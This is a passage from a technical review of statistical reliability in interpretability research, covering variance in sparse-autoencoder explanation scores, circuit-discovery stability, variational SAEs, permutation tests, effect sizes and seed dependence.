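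The gap of 0.154 is five times that. Van der Ben and colleagues report it as a small-to-medium effect (Cohen's $d$ = −0.44). That is correct for the overlap between individual features, but the difference in averages is clear. If researchers had scored these SAEs in two papers using different random draws, the draws alone would have given the difference a standard deviation of about 0.34, more than twice the gap.

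A fairer comparison of the five sources uses only average scores. These are the standard deviations of the averages between conditions on Pythia, calculated from the reported means:

| What varied | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.060 | 0.014 |
| Examples | 0.239 | 0.007 |
| Explainer | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Wording | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Architecture | 0.077 | 0.012 |

Architecture now ranks second for both scores. Its share of the summed variances rises from 2% to 9% for simulation and from 1% to about a third for detection. These figures are rough and slightly overstate architecture's share, because the three dictionaries contributed different features. But they show that the pipeline's dominance depends largely on whether we compare single features or averages.

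The large effect of the draw also applies only to pipelines that sample texts at random. The other four experiments used the ten texts that most strongly activated each feature, and these stay the same unless the corpus changes.

### What the design cannot separate

Van der Ben and colleagues call their design "partially crossed". They changed one factor at a time, so they scored the three architectures on only one corpus, with one explainer. Two SAEs that share a pipeline also share its main effects, so the risk in comparing them is that architecture interacts with the pipeline. Matryoshka might do better on web text, for example, and worse on code. The experiment has no data on this, but scoring all three SAEs on all four corpora would provide it.

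The test also compares the combined variance of four pipeline components with the variance from architecture alone. If all five sources had the same variance, the pipeline would still account for 80% of the total. Individual pipeline choices don't always account for more variance than architecture does. For detection on Apertus, architecture has a larger share than explainer or wording, and its share is close to that of examples.

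Another weakness is that each factor has only two to five levels. A standard deviation estimated from three architectures has a 95% interval that runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. The reported interval for architecture, 1% to 5%, is too narrow to include that uncertainty and probably reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of features.

Each architecture had only one dictionary, so the architecture component also includes chance variation between training runs. The scorer was always Gemini Flash, and varying the scorer might have added another large component. This would matter when comparing papers, which often use different scorers.

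The architectures compared on Apertus also differed in sparsity, which may explain their different scores. The standard SAE had about 4,000 features active per token, and the other two had about 160. The same BatchTopK dictionary, with nominally the same settings, averaged 0.700 for detection in the architecture experiment but 0.617 in the explainer experiment. This unexplained difference is as large as the gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka (0.619), and that gap accounts for much of the 15% share. One possible cause is that features with few activating texts entered one experiment but not the other. On the Pile, only 130 of the 244 active Apertus features had ten activating texts.

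The corpus component is also ambiguous because a lower score on one corpus can be informative rather than noise. A feature for legal citations, for example, should be harder to explain from computer code. One Pythia feature got a description about bacteria and infections on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub, with fairly similar scores. Another feature's score dropped from 0.81 on the Pile to 0.44 on Wikipedia, where its description changed to "disclosures, revelations, or directives".

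Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that scores are unstable even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. That is a reasonable argument, but the two collections still differ, partly because the Pile also contains code and scientific papers. Comparing scores on two separate samples from the Pile would be a cleaner test. If scores changed as much between those samples as between the Pile and C4, sampling noise would be enough to explain the instability.

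The evidence therefore supports two of the paper's warnings, against choosing individual features from one noisy run and against comparing simulation scores from different pipelines. It doesn't show that comparing averages within one pipeline is meaningless.

### Cues that every pipeline setting shares

A variance decomposition can detect only what changes between conditions. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) checked whether test items reveal the right answer without the description, a problem that could be present in every condition.

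Chen studied 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 Small features on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. The program that built the test marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the inactive texts and 1.9 in the active ones, so a simple rule could classify texts by counting the marks. The rule was given the number of marks used for inactive texts and answered "no" whenever the count equalled it. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838.

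This shows that a high fuzzing score is possible without any understanding of the feature, but not that the language models used the cue. To check, Chen rebuilt the items so that active and inactive texts had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy changed by only −0.001 (interval −0.005 to 0.003). The gap between the only pair of SAEs that Chen could rescore also hardly changed.

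Chen concludes that the level of a score is weak evidence about the description, but that nobody has shown the published rankings of dictionaries to be wrong. Chen's remedy is to report, beside each score, the best result that a rule can achieve on the same items without the description. Even a perfectly repeatable score could fail both this comparison and the random-model control from an earlier section, in which *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found similar scores for SAEs on trained and untrained models.

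### A stability check for explanation scores

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check that researchers can run before interpreting their scores:

1. Choose one part of the pipeline to vary. They recommend the random draw of examples, because it is cheap to repeat and often causes the most instability.
2. Score the same features several times, changing only that part.
3. Compute the ICC. Below 0.5, treat the scores as unreliable.
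4. Compute the lift for the top-ranked features. If it is below 2, assume that another run would select different ones.

They also ask papers to report the corpus and its size, how many examples the explainer saw and how the researchers chose them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. The list should also include the scorer and the number of dictionary seeds.

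Both thresholds concern individual features, so they suit a team that wants to select features for steering or close inspection. If the scores fail, the team can average several draws. Averaging $K$ draws divides the noise variance by $K$, so an ICC of $r$ for one draw becomes

$$\frac{Kr}{1+(K-1)\,r}$$

Detection on Pythia, with an ICC of 0.18, would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75.

When two dictionaries are compared, the check can fail even if the averages are precise, as with detection above. It can also pass when the comparison is unreliable, because a high ICC for one dictionary doesn't show how much scores vary between training seeds. A better check would score both dictionaries on the same draws, report the difference for each draw, and repeat this with dictionaries from other seeds.

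### The same problem in circuit discovery

Interpretability researchers also look for circuits, small sets of connections inside a model that carry out a particular task. Most papers on circuits also report one result from one dataset. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the result varies with the data and the method.

To find a circuit, researchers first measure how important each connection, or edge, is. They run the model on a prompt $x$, replace the signal through edge $e$ with the signal from an altered prompt $x'$, and record the change in the output:

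$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

$M_e$ is the signal through the edge and $Y$ is the output measure, such as how much more likely the model is to give the right answer than a wrong one. Researchers average this score over many prompts and keep the edges that matter most. Because the exact calculation is slow, most use a gradient-based approximation called edge attribution patching.

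Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's importance across prompts was typically about half the mean. When they used the approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many prompts can reduce the noise from single prompts, as it can for explanation scores. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to a tenth of the mean. But the final step keeps or drops each edge by comparing its score with a cutoff, so even a small error can add or remove an edge whose score is near the cutoff.

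To measure the effect on whole circuits, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the search on each. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, with three standard tasks. These are the average Jaccard indices between circuits from different samples:

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
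| Choose a singular or plural verb | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Complete a later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The Jaccard index averaged 0.56 overall. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, for calling a circuit stable. Only the verb circuit in GPT-2 Small meets this minimum, and with the default settings it consists of a single edge.

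Circuits were more alike when the prompts came from newly generated datasets (0.79 on average) or paraphrases (0.80) than when they came from bootstrap samples. These two averages cover different settings because the paraphrase experiment did not include the verb task. On the five settings common to all three experiments, the averages are 0.43 for bootstrap samples, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

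Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts. But new datasets should vary at least as much as resamples of one dataset, unless they differ in some other way, such as size. The circuits also differed in quality. When the task was to name a recipient, the bootstrap circuits for Llama 3.2 1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Some of the instability may therefore come from searches that failed to find a working circuit.

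The circuit found also depended on the search method. For the year task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one variant of the search produced a circuit of 28 edges and another produced a circuit of 10. The circuits shared only three edges. Each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them.

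## Tracing a gap between dictionary methods to its causes

A new type of SAE usually differs from the old one in several ways, only one of which is the idea its designers want to test. A difference in scores may come from that idea or from something nobody meant to test, such as how the code scales a penalty. Variational SAEs are a useful case because the algebra predicts almost no difference from a simpler method.

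### Two forms of the same penalty

An ordinary encoder gives each feature a value. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, made it output a mean $\mu_i$ instead and drew the feature's value at random from a normal distribution around that mean. They hoped that the noise would push features apart, because each feature would then take up an area rather than a single direction. Training also penalises the KL divergence between these distributions and a standard normal:

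$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2\right)$$

Baker and Li fixed every variance $\sigma_i^2$ at 1. The last three terms then cancel, which leaves

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \mu \rVert^2,$$

half the squared length of the code. Apart from the noise, a variational SAE (vSAE) that uses TopK should therefore be the same as a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty.

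The gradient of an L2 penalty is proportional to each value, so it weakens as the value approaches zero. The penalty therefore shrinks codes without making them sparse. This is probably why the KL penalty alone did not produce sparse codes in the first experiments, and why Baker and Li added TopK.

Baker and Li compared the vSAE with an ordinary TopK SAE on the first layer of Pythia-70M. The vSAE had many more dead features and preserved the model's predictions less well, but it did better at removing spurious correlations (SCR) and at targeted perturbation (TPP). Baker and Li concluded that the penalty must have caused the dead features, because the two methods differed only in the sampling and the penalty, and they thought sampling was unlikely to kill features.

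Elimination works only if the list of differences is complete. The equations in the paper show others. The vSAE subtracts the decoder's bias before encoding and has no ReLU, whereas the ordinary SAE has a ReLU and doesn't subtract the bias.

The advantage in TPP is doubtful for a separate reason. It was largest when the test ablated about 64 features, and Chanin found that with 50 or more ablated features, TPP scores fell during training in all four SAEs tested. A mostly dead dictionary might do well on such a measure for the same reason that it reconstructs badly.

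### Matching details one at a time

Two programs can implement the same equation and still behave differently. A penalty on the code can cover all 2,048 features or only the $k$ that TopK keeps. In the vSAE it covers all of them, so it shrinks even the features that TopK discards, and Baker and Li attribute the dead features to this. If one program sums the penalty over features and the other averages it, the same coefficient makes the penalty 2,048 times as strong in the first. Unless the program fixes the length of the decoder directions, an SAE can lower an L2 penalty, like an L1 penalty, by shrinking its code and lengthening those directions to compensate.

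The algebra is a reason to test a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty, a control that the 2025 experiments did not include. If it had as many dead features as the vSAE, the random sampling would not be needed to explain them. If the counts differed, a team could look for the cause by matching the implementation details one at a time and comparing the two methods again after each change, with several seeds per method.

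The gaps may not all shrink together. If two unmatched details push a measure in opposite directions and cancel, matching one of them opens a gap in that measure, even while it closes a gap in another. Here is an invented example with two details:

| Details matched | Gap in explained variance | Gap in live features |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.030 | 0 points |
| Only the first | 0.005 | +12 points |
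| Only the second | 0.025 | −12 points |
| Both | 0 | 0 points |

The two methods initially seem to agree on live features. Someone who matched only the first detail would see a 12-point gap appear and might blame that change, but the second detail causes the gap.

In this example each detail has a fixed effect, so its contribution is the same in any order. If the details interact, their contributions depend on the order, as in the sequential decompositions of variance described earlier. Five details can be matched in 120 orders and have 32 combinations, but matching them one at a time tests only six. Running all 32 combinations with five seeds each would take 160 training runs. A half-sized design with 16 combinations, like Sengupta's, would take 80 runs and still separate the five main effects from the interactions between pairs, if higher-order interactions are negligible.

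The order in which the details are matched doesn't affect the final gap. If the gap disappears once every detail is matched, the details together account for it. That would be strong evidence against attributing the gap to the variational idea, but much weaker evidence about how much each detail contributed.

### How many seeds a permutation test needs

In Baker and Li's comparison, the vSAE explained slightly less variance than the ordinary SAE, except at $k = 256$, where the two were equal. The paper doesn't report the spread between seeds, which is needed to judge such small gaps. With several seeds per method, a permutation test can show whether seed variation could explain a gap. If the method makes no difference, the labels on the runs are arbitrary, and every division of the scores into two groups of equal size is equally likely. The p-value is the fraction of these divisions that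 give a gap at least as large as the observed one.

In the invented example from the section on nested designs, model A's three dictionaries had average scores of 0.71, 0.65 and 0.75, and model B's had 0.78, 0.71 and 0.83. There are 20 ways to divide these six scores into two groups of three. B leads by at least the observed gap in three of them, and A leads by at least that much in another three, so the two-sided p-value is 6/20 = 0.30. The t-test gave a p-value of 0.20.

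Even if every score in one arm beats every score in the other, the real division and its mirror image both count. With $n$ seeds per arm, the two-sided p-value therefore can't go below

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

| Seeds per arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 12 | 2,704,156 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 13 | 10,400,600 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

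With three seeds per arm, this test cannot give a p-value of 0.05 or lower, however large the gap. Particle physicists require five standard deviations to announce a discovery, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. This test needs at least 13 seeds per arm to reach that standard. Pairing the runs by seed would raise the requirement to 22 pairs, because the smallest p-value a sign-flip test on $n$ pairs can give is $2/2^n$.

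With 13 seeds, a difference can reach five standard deviations only if the arms' scores are completely or almost completely separated. If the scores are normally distributed, this usually happens once the gap between the arms is about four times the standard deviation between seeds.

Most software doesn't try every division but draws some at random. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that many published p-values from such tests were too small. If $b$ of $m$ random divisions are at least as extreme as the real one, researchers often report $b/m$, which can be zero. The safe formula is

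$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

With 10,000 random divisions, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. To claim a difference of five standard deviations, a team would need more than 1.7 million random divisions, so it could reasonably use all 10.4 million possible ones instead.

The error matters most when a team runs many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove these false positives. The same would happen to a team that tested 30,000 features this way.

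### Large effect sizes from small gaps

Cohen's $d$ divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar y_B - \bar y_A}{s}$$

In the experiments with frozen baselines, the explained variance of Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAEs had a standard deviation of only 0.001 between seeds, so a gap of 0.01 gives $d = 10$. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, but in their studies $s$ usually measures differences between people, whereas here it measures differences between training runs that vary only in their seed. A very large $d$ here means that the gap is easy to detect, but one percentage point of explained variance may still be too small to matter.

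The choice of $s$ can greatly change how large a gap appears. In the study of explanation scores by van der Ben and colleagues, a gap of 0.154 between two SAE types had a $d$ of only −0.44, because $s$ was the spread between individual features. The gap of 0.01 above is 15 times smaller, but its $d$ is more than 20 times larger in magnitude. Anyone who reports $d$ should state what $s$ measures and give the raw gap beside it.

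The opposite mistake is to read a tiny gap as proof that two methods are equal. Suppose a team finds a gap of 0.0002, with a standard deviation of 0.001 and 13 seeds per arm. The gap has a standard error of about 0.0004, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.0006 to 0.0010. The experiment could easily have missed a true gap of 0.0005.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, point out that a non-significant result can arise because there is no meaningful difference or because the experiment was too small or too noisy to find one. An equivalence test can tell these apart. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests:

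1. Before seeing the data, choose the smallest gap that would matter, $\Delta$.
2. Test whether the true gap is above $-\Delta$, and separately whether it is below $\Delta$.
3. Call the methods equivalent only if both tests succeed. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

In the invented example, the 90% interval would be roughly −0.0005 to 0.0009. The two methods would easily pass the equivalence test with a margin of 0.002, but they would fail with a margin of 0.0005, and the team would then need more seeds. The team can't choose the margin fairly after seeing the interval. Passing would show only that the methods are equivalent in explained variance, not that their features are equivalent.

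### Fifteen dictionaries against one subtraction

A small spread between seeds makes gaps in reconstruction easy to measure. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) had the opposite problem in a test of causal effects. The model, AION-1, learned from images of the sky and data derived from them, including maps of where a survey's software had detected objects. Shifting such a map by 25 pixels typically changed the model's brightness estimate for a galaxy by 79%, although the image stayed the same.

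Kendiukhov tried to undo this damage by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. The simplest vector was a difference of means, the average activation with correct maps minus the average with shifted maps. Kendiukhov also trained a BatchTopK SAE and built a vector from the features that responded most selectively to correct maps. All the vectors had the same length. Recovery is the share of the lost brightness that a vector restores.

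The 15 dictionaries covered three sizes and three values of $k$, with two extra seeds for each size at $k = 32$. Their recovery ranged from 26.0% to 74.7%, with a median of 52.2%. The difference of means recovered 64.3% and beat 13 of the 15. A random vector recovered 13.4%, so the dictionaries had found something real. These are the nine dictionaries with $k = 32$:

| Features | Variance left unexplained, three seeds | Recovery, three seeds |
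|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4.9%, 4.9%, 4.9% | 62.8%, 63.9%, 45.5% |
| 8,192 | 3.2%, 3.2%, 3.1% | 31.5%, 26.0%, 34.2% |
| 32,768 | 4.8%, 4.8%, 5.1% | 54.2%, 69.7%, 52.2% |

With 2,048 features, changing the seed moved recovery by up to 18.4 points, more than the 12.1-point gap between the median dictionary and the difference of means. Kendiukhov concludes that a causal test of one dictionary from one seed is uninformative about dictionaries in general.

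In a nested analysis of the nine dictionaries, the standard deviation between seeds is about 8.5 points, and the seed accounts for 24% of the variance in recovery and the size for 76% (F = 10.5, p about 0.01). These shares are rough because there are only three sizes. All three dictionaries with 8,192 features did far worse than the difference of means, so any one of them would have led to the right conclusion about that size. The seed changed the conclusion only at 32,768 features, where one dictionary beat the difference of means and two did worse.

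The best result, 74.7%, came from a dictionary with 32,768 features and $k = 16$, a setting that Kendiukhov trained only once. The highest of 15 noisy scores is probably flattering, so retraining it with new seeds would be the obvious next step. (The dictionaries may also be better than they look. Kendiukhov chose features by how selectively they responded, not by their causal effect, and notes that training was not exactly repeatable even with a fixed seed, which adds to the measured spread.)

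Reconstruction error did not help identify which dictionaries recovered the most. For the same nine dictionaries, the seed accounts for only about 1% of the variance in reconstruction error. Across all 15, dictionaries with a larger error recovered slightly more, but the correlation was 0.33 and could easily be due to chance. Principal component analysis left 24% of the variance unexplained at $k = 32$, far more than any dictionary, but recovered 72.4%.

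### Which outcomes depend on the seed

**Reconstruction** hardly depends on the seed. Its standard deviation between seeds was about 0.001 among Kendiukhov's nine dictionaries with $k = 32$. Li's five dictionaries on layer 6 of DINOv2 left between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variance unexplained, although only 12% of their matched features had interchangeable effects. A few seeds are enough to compare methods on reconstruction, and one may be enough if the methods are fairly different.

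**The identity of features** depends on it heavily, and more so in large dictionaries. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their dictionaries on Gemini embeddings with a new seed:

| Features | Matched in the other seed | Matched in every larger dictionary: first seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% |

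In one dictionary, nearly half the features changed with the seed, but the share that matched in every larger dictionary barely changed. (The largest dictionary also had twice the $k$ of the others.) A claim about the fraction of features with some property can therefore hold for new seeds even when a list of those features does not.

**Causal and probing scores** range from steady to almost entirely seed-driven. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored nine checkpoints from every run. These are some of the variance shares:

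| Score | SAE variant | Seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Explanation score | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| Causal editing (RAVEL disentangle) | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| SCR, 20 features ablated | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Chanin treats a variant share above 20% as reliable evidence of a difference, because noise alone almost never produces one in simulations. Seven of 34 scores passed this threshold. But the simulations treat all 108 results for a score as independent, which is the same mistake as pooling draws from one dictionary. If we use the variation between seeds as the error term, the difference in causal editing is no longer significant (p above 0.1), while the 113-dataset probing result still is. For SCR with 20 features, the four variants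 differ by less than expected from seed variation alone, so the estimated variant effect is zero.

The two probing scores suggest a reason for these differences. Both measure how well one feature can identify a concept, but one averages over 113 datasets and the other over five, and they fit their classifiers differently. Scores that rely on a few chosen features, such as Kendiukhov's recovery and SCR, depend heavily on whether the run happened to learn those features. Reconstruction uses the whole dictionary, so one feature can make up for another.

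With a standard deviation of 8.5 points between seeds, a comparison would need about nine seeds per type of dictionary to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference in recovery. Testing more features from the same two dictionaries is no substitute for training with more seeds. Jedryszek and Crook found that steering succeeded in 13.0% of 555 trials with an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights and in 6.3% of 900 trials without it (p < 0.0001). Those trials came from one dictionary of each kind, so the p-value is weak evidence that the difference would hold with new seeds. The comparison also left out 115 of the 300 features from the penalised dictionary because they had no valid explanation. Counting their trials as failures would lower that dictionary's success rate to 8.0%, and the difference would no longer be significant.

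Some apparent disagreement about causal effects comes from measurement, not training. To measure a feature's effect, researchers usually ablate it at the token where it is most active, and that token depends on the dictionary. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six SAEs from the same starting weights with different settings, so that same-numbered features could be compared. On Gemma-2-2B, a feature was most active at the same token in two of these dictionaries only 13.9% of the time.

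Noël then treated feature and dictionary as crossed factors. Their interaction measures how far the dictionaries disagree about which features matter:

| Model | Interaction, each dictionary's own tokens | Interaction, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Both columns use the same features, so the choice of token explains most of the disagreement. However, these features were active in all six dictionaries at common tokens, which probably makes them unusually consistent. Across all the features Noël sampled, the interaction was 18.4% and 24.8% when each dictionary used its own tokens. Dictionaries with different starting weights would probably disagree more, and features without a counterpart can't be compared at a shared token.
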